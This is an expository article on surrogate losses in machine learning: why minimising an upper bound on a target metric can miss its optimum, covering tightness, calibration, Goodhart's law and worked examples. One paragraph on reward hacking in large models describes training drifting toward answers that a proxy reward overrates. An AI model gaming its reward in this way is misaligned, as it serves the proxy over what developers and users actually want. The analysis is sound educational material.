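# Why minimising an upper bound on a metric can miss the metric's optimum: surrogate losses, tightness and Goodhart's law

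## Target metrics, surrogate losses and Goodhart's law

In machine learning, a surrogate loss is a function that a training procedure minimises in place of the target metric, the quantity people care about. The target metric is typically something like the share of cases a system gets wrong. Engineers seldom train on it directly because the standard methods need a number that changes slightly when the system changes slightly, whereas a count of mistakes usually stays the same and then jumps. Many popular surrogates are upper bounds, which means that the surrogate is at least as large as the target for every version of the system. Goodhart's law, an adage from monetary economics that measures stop working once people aim for them, is a reason to doubt that minimising such a surrogate also minimises the target.

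### Scores and decisions

A spam filter is built around a scorer, a function s that gives each email x a number s(x). Suppose the scorer starts from −1, adds 1.5 if the email contains the word "prize", adds 0.5 for every link, and subtracts 2 if the sender is in the user's address book. An email from a stranger then scores 1.5 if it contains "prize" and two links, and −0.5 if it contains one link but not "prize".

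A spam filter can turn a score into a decision with a threshold, sending the email to the spam folder if its score is above 0 and to the inbox otherwise. The other common way to use scores is to sort by them. An administrator with 10,000 suspicious emails and time to read 50 would read the 50 with the highest scores. Multiplying every score by ten changes neither kind of decision, because thresholding at 0 depends only on the sign of each score and sorting depends only on their order.

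Write y = +1 for an email that really is spam and y = −1 for one that isn't. The product m = y·s(x) is the margin. It is positive when the filter is right, negative when it is wrong, and far from zero when the score is emphatic. The 0–1 loss is 1 if m ≤ 0 and 0 if m > 0, so its average over all email is the filter's error rate. (Counting a margin of exactly zero as an error is a convention, which Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, also use when they define the loss.)

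### Why the 0–1 loss is hard to minimise

Gradient training repeatedly computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose the stranger's one-link email is spam, so the filter has made an error. Raising the weight on links from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the score from −0.50 to −0.49, but the email still lands in the inbox and the error count doesn't change. The email changes folders, and its loss drops from 1 to 0, only when the link weight passes 1. The slope of the error rate on a finite set of emails is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, note that the stochastic gradient method, which steps down the slope computed from a few examples at a time, "fails entirely" on this loss.

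Other methods don't need slopes, but even they may be unable to find a good linear scorer in a reasonable time. A linear scorer adds up weighted features, as the filter above does. Suppose a rule of the form "contains all of these words and none of those", with lists of any length, labels 99% of a set of emails correctly. Some linear scorer does just as well, because any such rule can be written as a weighted sum with a threshold. But *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) shows that finding a linear scorer that gets even 51% of the emails right is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every such set unless P = NP.

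This is a worst-case result, and the problem may be easier on real email. Exact search is also possible when the problem is small. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) gives a method whose running time grows like N^(D+1) for N examples with D features. With 1,000 emails, that is on the order of a billion steps for two features, which is feasible, but 10^33 for ten features.

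### Three common surrogates

The usual way out is to replace the step at m = 0 with a curve that slopes. Three curves come up again and again:

- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), from support vector machines;
- the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), from logistic regression;
- the exponential loss, e^(−m), from AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one.

All three are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never dips below it. With a linear scorer, the average loss is also convex in the weights, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't a global one. This guarantee doesn't hold for a neural network, but the slope of these losses is still useful for training. In the example above, the nudge to the link weight left the 0–1 loss at 1 but lowered the hinge loss from 1.50 to 1.49, a change that gradient training can use.

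| Loss | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic, natural log | 1.313 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.127 |
| Logistic, divided by ln 2 | 1.895 | 1 | 0.452 | 0.183 |
| Exponential | 2.718 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.135 |

The third row is an exception. At m = 0 the plain logistic loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, below the 0–1 loss of 1, and it stays below for all margins between about −0.54 and 0. Dividing by ln 2 raises the curve just enough to make it an upper bound. This multiplies every scorer's loss by the same constant, so it doesn't change which scorer has the lowest average loss.

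Unlike the 0–1 loss, the logistic and exponential losses are still positive for a correctly classified email with a margin of 1. All three surrogates also penalise an error more heavily the further its margin is below zero. At m = −10 the 0–1 loss is still 1, but the hinge loss is 11, the scaled logistic loss is about 14.4 and the exponential loss is about 22,000. Under the exponential loss, a single badly misclassified email can therefore outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

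### Notation

A loss measures how bad a scorer's output is on one case, and a risk is the average loss over the population from which the data come. For each scorer s, T(s) is the value of the target metric and U(s) is the value of the surrogate. Lower is better for both. For the spam filter, T(s) is the risk under the 0–1 loss (roughly, the error rate on all future email), and U(s) is the risk under, for example, the hinge loss. A proxy is any quantity that people optimise in place of the target, so every surrogate is a proxy, even if it is not an upper bound.

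Training searches within some scorer class, the set of scorers available to it. For the filter above the class might be every choice of the four numbers in the recipe. Theorists often consider the class of all functions. Within the class,

- s*, the optimal scorer, has the lowest T;
- ŝ, the surrogate minimiser, has the lowest U.

Either may be tied with others. Occasionally U has no minimum. For example, if some linear scorer classifies every training email correctly, scaling up its weights keeps shrinking the logistic loss towards zero without reaching it. In such cases it makes more sense to consider a sequence of scorers whose U approaches its infimum.

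The regret of a scorer is its risk minus the lowest attainable risk. The increase in target risk from training on U instead of T is therefore T(ŝ) − T(s*), the regret of ŝ within the class. A problem is realisable if some scorer in the class makes no errors, that is, if T(s*) = 0. A surrogate is calibrated if, when the scorer can be any function, driving the surrogate's regret to zero always drives the target's regret to zero.

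The gap is g(s) = U(s) − T(s), which is never negative when U is an upper bound on T. The bound is tight at the optimum if g(s*) = 0 at an optimal scorer s*.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the standard decomposition of a trained model's shortfall into three sources: the model class may contain no ideal model, the data are a finite sample, and the optimiser stops before reaching the minimum. Comparing ŝ with s* leaves out all three, so training would still produce ŝ even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser.

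### Goodhart's law

The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the name "Goodhart's Law" to a paper that the economist Charles Goodhart wrote for its July 1975 conference in Sydney. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own account reposted by a central-banking blog, explains that central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation, and each tended to guide policy by whichever measure of the money supply had until then tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart remarked, in what he meant as a throwaway line, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control.

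The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is the proxy that people optimise, not the target metric T, which is what they want.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and goal, so the winner's proxy value tends to flatter it.
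- Extremal: hard selection leads into unusual territory, where the relationship that held in ordinary cases no longer does.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention alters the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher simply rewrites the grades.
- Adversarial: other agents with their own aims exploit the choice of proxy, as spammers do when they learn which words a filter penalises.

The regressional variant has a direct counterpart for surrogates. Since U(s) = T(s) + g(s), minimising U favours scorers with a low target value and a small gap, and it accepts an increase in either if the other falls by more. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model the discrepancy is random noise, but here the loss formulas and the population together determine g(s) for every scorer, which makes the surrogate case much easier to analyse.

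The damage depends on how the discrepancy between proxy and goal relates to the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines a goal G and a proxy M = G + ξ, both to be maximised, where ξ is the discrepancy. Majka and El-Mhamdi study the average of G among cases where M exceeds a threshold m, as m grows.

If G and ξ are jointly normal and G has the larger variance, the average of G keeps rising in proportion to m. It is about 0.8m when the variances are 4 and 1 and the two are uncorrelated. The correlation between M and G within the selected cases still shrinks to zero, but Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign because the goal keeps rising. In another of their examples, the goal has an exponential distribution and the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are comparatively common. The discrepancy also tends to be large when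 G is small. The average of G then falls to its minimum as m rises, which they call the strong form of the law. They also define a weak form, in which the goal stays bounded below its maximum, and a "no Goodhart" case, in which the proxy remains informative and the goal reaches its maximum. Knowing that a proxy differs from the goal is therefore not enough to predict failure.

### Known and unknown targets

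The error rate of a spam filter is a known target with a formula, and anyone with a labelled sample of emails can estimate T(ŝ) after training. They generally can't work out T(s*), because that requires finding s*, and they used a surrogate because finding s* is hard. A measured error rate of 8% might therefore be the best the class can do, or four times the best.

No such formula exists for a chatbot's answer. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r* for what developers want from an answer, which nobody observes, and r̃ for the proxy reward that training maximises, which is built from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks. They define the "proxy gap" as r* − r̃. Flipping the signs turns these rewards into losses, T = −r* and U = −r̃, and the proxy gap is then the gap g. But g is negative wherever the proxy overrates an answer, so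 U lies below T there, and maximising r̃ tends to lead towards such answers. Showing that U is an upper bound on an unknown target therefore takes a separate argument, which some methods for learned rewards try to supply.

The two situations can overlap. A spam filter's known target, the 0–1 loss, treats a job offer sent to the spam folder and a newsletter let into the inbox as equally bad. No user sees them that way, so the 0–1 loss is itself a stand-in for an objective that nobody has written down. Even if ŝ matched s* exactly, the filter could still fall short of that objective.

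### The tempting inference

For a known target, the reasoning that makes upper bounds attractive goes like this:

1. U(s) ≥ T(s) for every scorer in the class.
2. Training finds ŝ, where U is lowest.
3. So T is lowest at ŝ too.

This is partly sound because, as Loog (2017) explains in *Supervised Classification*, the minimiser's error can't exceed the surrogate value it attains. If U(ŝ) = 0.03, the filter gets at most 3% of emails wrong, which is good enough for many purposes. If the data are noisy and U(ŝ) = 0.7, the same guarantee allows an error rate of up to 70%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The guarantee doesn't show how far ŝ is from s* in either case.

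Hardt and Recht introduce the step from hinge loss to 0–1 loss with the words "we hope", which is about the right level of confidence. The upper-bound property is also easy to obtain. Bartlett and colleagues prove that every calibrated loss of the margin becomes an upper bound on the 0–1 loss when multiplied by a suitable constant, and such a constant, like the ln 2 above, does not change ŝ. Step 3 also requires knowing how large the gap is at s* and how much it varies between scorers.

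## When an upper bound guarantees the right answer

If a surrogate lies above the target everywhere and equals it at an optimal scorer s*, then every scorer ŝ that minimises the surrogate is also optimal, however loose the bound is elsewhere. This is because the regret of ŝ is at most the gap between the surrogate and the target at s*, which is zero.

### The gap inequality

The surrogate is the target plus the gap, U = T + g, so the regret of ŝ equals

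T(ŝ) − T(s*) = [U(ŝ) − U(s*)] + g(s*) − g(ŝ).

The term in brackets is zero or negative, because no scorer in the class has a lower U than ŝ. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger. For an upper bound g(ŝ) is at least zero, so dropping −g(ŝ) as well can only make it larger again. Together the two steps give

T(ŝ) − T(s*) ≤ g(s*) − g(ŝ) ≤ g(s*).

In words, ŝ can have a worse target value than s* only if it has a smaller gap, and its target value is then worse by at most the difference between the two gaps.

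The same argument works for any scorer r in the class, optimal or not, and gives T(ŝ) − T(r) ≤ g(r) − g(ŝ) ≤ g(r). If some spam filter in the class gets 12% of emails wrong and has a gap of 0.01, then ŝ gets at most 13% wrong, however large the gap at s* is.

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning use the same argument with the signs flipped. A system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed set of past data. It gives every policy a pessimistic estimate, below its true value, and picks the policy with the highest estimate. Li, Ma and Srebro prove the inequality from the same three differences in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022). *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it when the system must also infer the rewards from preferences.

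### An example with three scorers

Suppose the class contains only three spam filters. Filter A gets 10% of emails wrong, B 30% and C 50%. All their correct answers have margins of at least 1, so the hinge loss on those emails is zero. A's errors are the largest, with margins of −7, compared with −1 for B's and −0.1 for C's. The hinge loss is 8 on each of A's errors, 2 on each of B's and 1.1 on each of C's, which gives the averages in the column for U.

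| Scorer | T | U (hinge) | Gap of U | T + 0.50 | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Minimising U selects C, the worst of the three. Its regret is 0.40, below the inequality's limit of 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. The difference of 0.25 is how much lower C scores than A on the surrogate, which is the bracketed term that the proof drops.

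The surrogate T + 0.50 is a worse approximation than U by most standards, with an average gap of 0.50 compared with 0.35. But minimising it selects A, because adding the same number to every scorer's target leaves their order unchanged. Here g(s*) − g(ŝ) is zero, so the inequality guarantees zero regret, whereas the weaker limit g(s*) = 0.50 would be almost useless. A constant gap is harmless at any size, but U fails because its gap is much larger at A than at C.

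The last column shows another upper bound, W, whose average gap of about 0.37 is slightly larger than U's. But W is tight at A, and minimising it selects A. Ranking the surrogates by their average distance from the target would put U first, even though U is the only one of the three that leads to the wrong scorer.

### Tightness at an optimal scorer

When g(s*) = 0, the inequality says that the regret of ŝ is at most zero, so ŝ is optimal. Writing out the whole chain shows a little more:

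T(s*) ≤ T(ŝ) ≤ U(ŝ) ≤ U(s*) = T(s*).

The two ends are equal, so everything in between has the same value, and the gap at ŝ is also zero. The minimisers of U are exactly the optimal scorers at which the bound is tight.

Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, expresses this kind of relationship between two measures as an inclusion of sets, where every minimiser of one also minimises the other. If U is tight at even one optimal scorer, every minimiser of U also minimises T. Some minimisers of T may not minimise U, because U can still exceed T at other optimal scorers.

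The chain also provides a test when the target is known. Engineers can compute T(ŝ) and U(ŝ) on the training data, and if U(ŝ) is larger, the bound isn't tight at any optimal scorer for those data. The hinge loss usually fails this test on noisy data, because its gap is zero only if every margin is at least 1 or exactly 0. A single email on the wrong side of the threshold makes the gap positive. If the bound fails the test, the guarantee doesn't apply, but ŝ may still be optimal.

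The condition holds for one ranking loss. The target in *Surrogate Functions for Maximizing Precision at the Top* (Kar, Narasimhan and Jain, 2015) is the number of irrelevant items among the k items with the highest scores. Each set of k items has a total, which is the sum of its items' scores plus 1 for each irrelevant item. The paper's "ramp" surrogate is the largest such total minus the sum of the k highest scores among relevant items.

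This is an upper bound because the actual top k is one of the sets considered, and its scores add up to at least as much as those of the best k relevant items. If a scorer puts some k relevant items at least 1 point above every irrelevant item, then replacing one of the best k relevant items with an irrelevant one adds 1 to the count and lowers the total score by at least 1, so no set has a higher total than the best k relevant items. The surrogate and the target are then both zero. Kar and colleagues describe the surrogate as "tight at the optimal scoring function" and observe that this, together with the upper-bound property, implies consistency. Earlier papers on structured prediction made related remarks about tightness, including Le and Smola's *Direct Optimization of Ranking Measures* (2008).

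The ramp surrogate is hard to minimise because it isn't convex. Kar and colleagues loosen it to obtain convex surrogates, but each loosening narrows the conditions under which they can prove tightness. They can prove the loosest surrogate tight only when every relevant item scores at least 1 point above every irrelevant item, including relevant items that would never have made the top k.

In their experiments on seven datasets, methods that used the tighter convex surrogate reached accurate solutions most consistently, while results with the looser one varied a good deal between tasks. But one algorithm based on the looser surrogate sometimes beat its counterpart based on the tighter one. This is consistent with the theory, which gives a sufficient condition and doesn't predict how well a loose bound will work.

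### Loose bounds that still work

It is possible to say exactly when a loose bound gives the right answer. Suppose s* is the only optimal scorer. Then s* is also the only minimiser of U if, for every other scorer s,

g(s*) − g(s) < T(s) − T(s*),

and otherwise it isn't. The advantage that s has in its gap must be smaller than its disadvantage on the target. In the three-scorer example C's gap is 0.65 smaller than A's while its target is only 0.40 larger, so C overtakes A.

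A tight bound satisfies the condition because the left side is zero or negative. A constant gap and any gap that grows with the target also satisfy it. For instance, U = 3T has a gap of 2T, which varies a lot between scorers but is smallest at the optimal scorer, so minimising U still minimises T.

An example that Holland constructs for a different purpose shows the logistic loss passing this test while very loose. The data consist of ordinary points and one outlier, and there are two linear scorers, each the negative of the other. Say the ordinary points make up 90% of the population. One scorer gets all of them right with a margin of 2 and gets the outlier wrong with a margin of −4, so its error rate is 10%. The other has the opposite margins and an error rate of 90%. The scaled logistic loss averages about 0.74 for the better scorer and 2.76 for the worse one. Its gap at the optimum is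 0.64, more than six times the target itself, and minimising it still selects the right scorer. (This depends on the outlier: if its margin were beyond −18 for the better scorer and 18 for the worse, the choice would flip.)

When the scorer can be any function, minimising a calibrated loss also minimises the metric, even if the loss is a loose bound on it. This guarantee can fail when the scorer must be linear. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) shows that minimising a convex surrogate may not find a good linear scorer, even when one with few errors exists.

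### What the surrogate's value reveals

After training, people know U(ŝ), which is always at least T(ŝ). If the bound is tight at ŝ, the two are equal, but this is not evidence that ŝ is the best scorer in the class. Suppose filter C's errors had margins of exactly 0 instead of −0.1. Its average hinge loss would be 0.50, equal to its error rate, but minimising U would still select C over A because U is far above the error rates of the alternatives.

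Proxies that aren't upper bounds lack even the guarantee on T(ŝ). Kar and colleagues discuss an older surrogate for their ranking target that subtracts the scores of all relevant items instead of just the best k. Suppose k = 1, two relevant items score 3 each and one irrelevant item scores 4. The top item is irrelevant, so the target is 1, but the older surrogate is 5 − 6 = −1. The ramp surrogate is 5 − 3 = 2. Kar and colleagues show that minimising the older surrogate can miss the optimum even when some scorer separates relevant from irrelevant items by a clear margin.

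Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on regret that covers arbitrary proxies. With the signs changed to match the notation here, it is

T(ŝ) − T(s*) ≤ min over s of [U(s) − T(s*)] + max over s of [T(s) − U(s)].

The minimum is small if there is at least one good option whose loss the proxy does not overstate by much. The maximum is the worst underestimate of the loss anywhere in the class, so a single bad underestimate can make it large. An upper bound never underestimates the loss, so the maximum is at most zero and can be dropped. This leaves the minimum, U(ŝ) − T(s*), which is at most g(s*).

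Buckman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between 1,000 actions, which can be pictured as slot machines. The first machine pays out 99% of the time, and each of the others pays out 1% of the time. The data contain 10,000 pulls of the first machine and one pull of each of the others. T is a machine's true rate of failing to pay, and the obvious proxy for it is the failure rate in the data.

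About ten of the bad machines will have paid out on their only pull, so their observed failure rate is 0. The first machine will almost certainly have failed at least once in 10,000 pulls. Minimising the proxy therefore selects a machine that fails 99% of the time over one that fails 1% of the time. The formula above gives the exact regret, (0 − 0.01) + (0.99 − 0) = 0.98.

Adding 1 to every observed failure rate turns this proxy into a valid upper bound, because no true failure rate exceeds 1. But it doesn't change which machine is selected, so the upper-bound property is worth little by itself. The selected machine now has a surrogate value of 1.00 and a gap of 0.01, while the first machine has a surrogate value of about 1.01 and a gap of about 1.00. Buckman and colleagues say this kind of blanket pessimism "would achieve nothing".

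A better surrogate adds a larger allowance to the observed failure rate when a machine has less data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives an upper bound on each machine's failure rate. For all 1,000 bounds to hold at once with 99.9% probability, the first machine needs an allowance of about 0.026, which makes its bound about 0.036. A machine with one pull needs an allowance of more than 2, so its bound is 1, the highest possible failure rate. Minimising this surrogate therefore selects the first machine.

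Having plenty of data about the best option helped. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result for problems with finitely many situations and actions. Their upper bound on regret shrinks like 1/√n for n observations. It depends on how often the data contain the best action in each situation, but not on how rarely they contain the other actions.

### Incomplete training and minima that are never reached

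Training seldom finds the exact minimum of U. Suppose it stops at a scorer s′ whose surrogate value is within δ of the lowest possible. The bracketed term in the proof is then at most δ instead of at most zero, and so

T(s′) − T(s*) ≤ g(s*) − g(s′) + δ ≤ g(s*) + δ.

If the bound is tight at the optimum, stopping 0.01 short of the surrogate's minimum adds at most one percentage point to the error rate. Stopping early may even lower the error rate when the bound is loose. In the three-scorer example, a procedure that stops within 0.05 of the minimum of U may return B, which has a surrogate value of 0.60 and an error rate of 30%, whereas running it to completion returns C, which has an error rate of 50%.

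Sometimes U has no minimiser, as with the logistic loss when some linear scorer classifies every training email correctly. The statement that every minimiser of U is optimal is then true but useless. Holland's result for highly expressive models avoids this problem by also covering sequences of scorers whose surrogate values approach the infimum.

The guarantee also holds if the bound becomes tight only in the limit. Suppose there are scorers r₁, r₂, … whose target values approach the infimum of T while their gaps approach zero. Their surrogate values U(rₙ) = T(rₙ) + g(rₙ) then approach the infimum of T too. The infimum of U can't be lower than that, because U is never below T, so the two infima are equal. Now take any sequence s₁, s₂, … that training might produce, with U(sₙ) approaching the infimum of U. Since T(sₙ) ≤ U(sₙ), the target values T(sₙ) also approach the infimum of T.

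Suppose the separating scorer has a margin of 1 on every email. Its scaled logistic loss is 0.452. Doubling the weights reduces the loss to 0.183, and multiplying them by ten reduces it to about 0.00007. The gap between the loss and the error rate is always positive, but it tends to zero as the weights grow. Training can reach zero errors before the gap closes, because the loss is an upper bound on the error rate and the error rate on 1,000 emails is a multiple of 0.001. Any scorer with an average loss below 0.001 therefore makes no errors on them.

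### Lower bounds can certify an optimum

For an upper bound, tightness matters at s*, which is usually unknown. A lower bound allows a check at a scorer that someone has already found. Let L(s) ≤ T(s) for every s, let q be a minimiser of L, and suppose that L(q) = T(q). Then for every scorer s,

T(q) = L(q) ≤ L(s) ≤ T(s),

so no scorer has a lower target value than q. Computing two numbers at q settles the matter for the whole class. The same check at the minimiser of an upper bound establishes only the value of the target there, as with filter C.

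Lower bounds of this kind are common in optimisation, where they usually come from relaxations. A relaxation replaces a hard problem with an easier one that allows more solutions, so its minimum can't be higher than the original minimum. Suppose a building has three junctions in a row, joined by two corridors, and each corridor needs a camera at one of its ends. The goal is to use as few cameras as possible. The relaxation allows fractions of a camera, as long as the fractions at the two ends of each corridor add up to at least 1. Its best solution is one whole camera at the middle junction. That is also a solution to the original problem, so it must be the best one there too.

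If the three junctions form a triangle with three corridors, the relaxation puts half a camera at each junction, for a total of 1.5. Cameras can't be split, so this does not directly certify a solution. But it proves that one camera is too few, and since two are enough, two is the minimum.

*Convex relaxation for finding planted influential nodes in a social network* (2013) calls it "fairly obvious but still useful" that if the relaxation returns a solution of zeros and ones, that solution is optimal for the original integer problem, wherever the data came from. *A note on Probably Certifiably Correct algorithms* (2015) defines a class of algorithms that, on random inputs, return with high probability both an optimal solution and a proof that it is optimal.

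The candidate solution can also come from elsewhere, because any candidate c whose target value T(c) equals the minimum of a lower bound is optimal. *Following a Unique Path* (2026) uses this approach in robotics to align two sets of measurements when some of the matches between them are wrong. A fast local solver, which may miss the global optimum depending on where it starts, proposes a solution, and a separate procedure tries to certify it. Researchers in this field call a relaxation tight if its minimum equals that of the original problem. *Learning to Design Convex Relaxations for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a chain of relaxations: if no step introduces any discrepancy, the recovered solution is globally optimal. This condition is also sufficient but not necessary, since errors from different steps may cancel.

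Such certificates can work well in practice. *$(\text{DNN})^2$* (2026) applies a relaxation to neural-network verification, which means proving that no permitted input makes a network produce an unacceptable output. On a small test network, the method found the exact global optimum in 95% of queries and never certified a suboptimal solution as optimal. In a further 0.075% of queries, the bound matched the true optimum to numerical precision but the method failed to certify it, which is a safer error than certifying a suboptimal solution.

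This approach is hard to use for training classifiers. A convex function that is bounded above on the whole real line must be constant, so any convex lower bound on the 0–1 loss is constant. Since the 0–1 loss is zero for positive margins, the best such bound is zero everywhere. If the margin m is restricted to the range from −10 to 10, max(0, −m/10) is a better lower bound, but it counts an error with a margin of −1 as only a tenth of an error. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every error, but its minimiser comes without a certificate.

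### Bounds that touch the target at the current guess

Majorise–minimise methods use upper bounds in yet another way. They construct a new bound at every step, and each bound touches the target at the current solution. *A Look at the Generalized Heron Problem through the Lens of Majorization-Minimization* (2012) credits the principle to the numerical analysts Ortega and Rheinboldt. Heng, Zhou and Lange (2025), in *Tactics for Improving Least Squares Estimation*, state two conditions. If sₜ is the current solution and Uₜ is the bound constructed there, then Uₜ(s) ≥ T(s) for all s, and Uₜ(sₜ) = T(sₜ). The next solution, sₜ₊₁, minimises Uₜ. It follows that

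T(sₜ₊₁) ≤ Uₜ(sₜ₊₁) ≤ Uₜ(sₜ) = T(sₜ).

The first inequality holds because Uₜ is an upper bound, and the second because sₜ₊₁ minimises it. This is the gap inequality with r set to the current solution. Since the gap at r is zero, the new solution is at least as good as the current one. But the current solution may be poor, and the argument doesn't show how the new one compares with s*.

The k-means algorithm for grouping data works this way. Its target is the sum of squared distances from each point to the nearest of k centres. Fixing which centre each point is assigned to gives an upper bound that is easy to minimise, since the best centre for a fixed group of points is their average. The bound equals the target at the current centres, because each point is assigned to the nearest one.

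Four points lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 1 unit high, with k = 2, and the centres start at the midpoints of the long sides. The two bottom corners are assigned to one centre and the two top corners to the other. Each centre is already the average of its pair, so the algorithm stops with a total squared distance of 16. Putting the centres at the midpoints of the short sides would reduce the total to 1. With the original assignments still fixed, however, the bound at that better solution is 33, so minimising the bound does not move the centres there. The current solution minimises the bound, and the bound is tight there, but the total is still 16 times the optimum.

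The general convergence results are correspondingly modest. *A Look at the Generalized Heron Problem* mentions convergence to a local minimum under suitable regularity conditions. Naderi, He and colleagues (2015) argue in *Generalized Majorization-Minimization* that the touching requirement is part of the problem, because it pulls each solution towards the last one and makes the outcome sensitive to the starting point. They drop it after the first step and require only that each new bound be no higher than the previous bound at the current solution. This prevents the minimum of the bound from rising between steps, but the target may still rise.

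This leaves a choice of bounds at each step, and Naderi and colleagues picked one at random. On clustering and image classification, the looser bounds led to better solutions than the standard method, and those solutions depended less on the starting point. But their theory, which assumes smooth functions, guarantees only convergence to a point where the slope of the target is zero.

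## Binary classification with unrestricted scorers: a loose bound that still works

Identical emails don't always deserve the same label. Suppose a newsletter is spam for the 70% of its recipients who never signed up for it, but not for the other 30%. A filter that reads only the text must treat every copy alike, so it gets at least 30% of the copies wrong. With noisy labels like these, neither the hinge loss nor the exponential loss is tight at any optimal scorer, so the guarantee from the previous section doesn't apply. Minimising either loss still produces the best possible classifier, as long as the scorer can be any function of the input.

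### One email with a noisy label

Suppose the newsletter is the only email in the population. A scorer is then just one number α, the score it gives the newsletter. Write η for the probability that the label is positive, here 0.7, and φ for a loss that depends only on the margin. The margin is α when a copy is spam and −α when it isn't, so the average loss is

C_η(α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α).

| Score α | −1 | −0.1 | 0.42 | 1 | 2 |
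|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Exponential loss | 2.013 | 1.045 | 0.917 | 1.073 | 2.311 |
| Hinge loss | 1.400 | 1.040 | 0.832 | 0.600 | 0.900 |

The exponential loss is lowest at α = ½ ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.42, where it equals 2√(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.917, about three times the error rate of 0.30. This gap of 0.617 is the smallest for any positive score, so the gap inequality alone would allow a regret of up to 0.617. The actual regret is zero because 0.42 has the right sign.

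The surrogate's minimiser has the correct sign because moving the score to the wrong side of zero shrinks the gap by less than it raises the error rate. Moving the score from 0.42 to just below zero shrinks the gap from 0.617 to about 0.30, a reduction of 0.317, but raises the error rate by 0.40. The surrogate therefore rises by about 0.083, to 1, and keeps rising as the score becomes more negative.

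The hinge loss is lowest at α = 1, where it is 0.60, twice the error rate. The same ratio holds for every η, because the lowest hinge loss is 2 min(η, 1 − η) and the lowest error rate is min(η, 1 − η). At its minimum, the bound is therefore loose by min(η, 1 − η), the error rate that no filter can avoid.

The hinge loss's minimiser is 1 for every η strictly between ½ and 1, so it reveals only which label is more likely. The exponential loss's minimiser is ½ ln(η/(1 − η)), from which η can be recovered. Reid and Williamson's *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) analyses losses of this latter kind as a proper loss combined with a link function. A proper loss is a loss on stated probabilities whose average is lowest when the stated probability is the true one, and a link function converts between probabilities and scores.

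### Classification calibration

Bartlett and colleagues turn the newsletter example into a general condition by comparing two numbers for each η. H(η) is the lowest value of C_η(α) over all scores. H⁻(η) is the lowest value over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign, which means scores with α(2η − 1) ≤ 0. The loss φ is classification-calibrated if

H⁻(η) > H(η) for every η ≠ ½.

At η = ½ both labels are equally good, so the condition doesn't apply there. For the newsletter, H⁻ is 1 under both losses, while H is 0.917 for the exponential loss and 0.60 for the hinge loss.

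The definition puts no condition on the size of the gap, and doesn't even require φ to be an upper bound. It applies to one input at a time, but Bartlett and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to what "calibrated" has meant so far, which is that for every population, target regret goes to zero whenever surrogate regret does. If φ fails the definition at some η, a population consisting of a single input with that η is a counterexample.

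A convex loss φ is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and φ′(0) < 0. These conditions suffice because the slope of C_η at α = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is negative when η is above ½. Some small positive score then has a lower loss than zero does, and because C_η is convex, its value at every negative score is at least its value at zero. The exponential and logistic losses meet both conditions. So does the hinge loss, whose kink is at a margin of 1 rather than 0.

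A kink at zero is more serious. Bartlett and colleagues construct a loss equal to e^(−2m) for margins m ≤ 0 and e^(−m) for m > 0. It is strictly convex, decreases everywhere and is an upper bound on the 0–1 loss, but its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero.

Consider an email that is spam with probability 0.6. Raising its score from 0 to a small ε lowers the loss by about ε on the spam copies and raises it by about 2ε on the others, for an average change of −0.6ε + 0.8ε = +0.2ε. Lowering the score also increases the average loss, so the minimum is at 0. The same happens for every spam probability η from ⅓ to ⅔. A filter that sends emails with a score of 0 to the inbox would misclassify 60% of the copies, while marking them all as spam would misclassify only 40%. A convex upper bound can therefore fail even with unlimited data and no restriction on the scorer.

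### The ψ-transform

Calibration alone doesn't show how much target regret a given amount of surrogate regret allows. Let θ = |2η − 1|. This is the extra error from choosing the less likely label, which for the newsletter is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Define

ψ̃(θ) = H⁻((1 + θ)/2) − H((1 + θ)/2).

ψ̃(θ) is the smallest surrogate regret that a score with the wrong sign can have at an input where the wrong label has classification regret θ. The ψ-transform, written ψ, is the largest convex function that never exceeds ψ̃.

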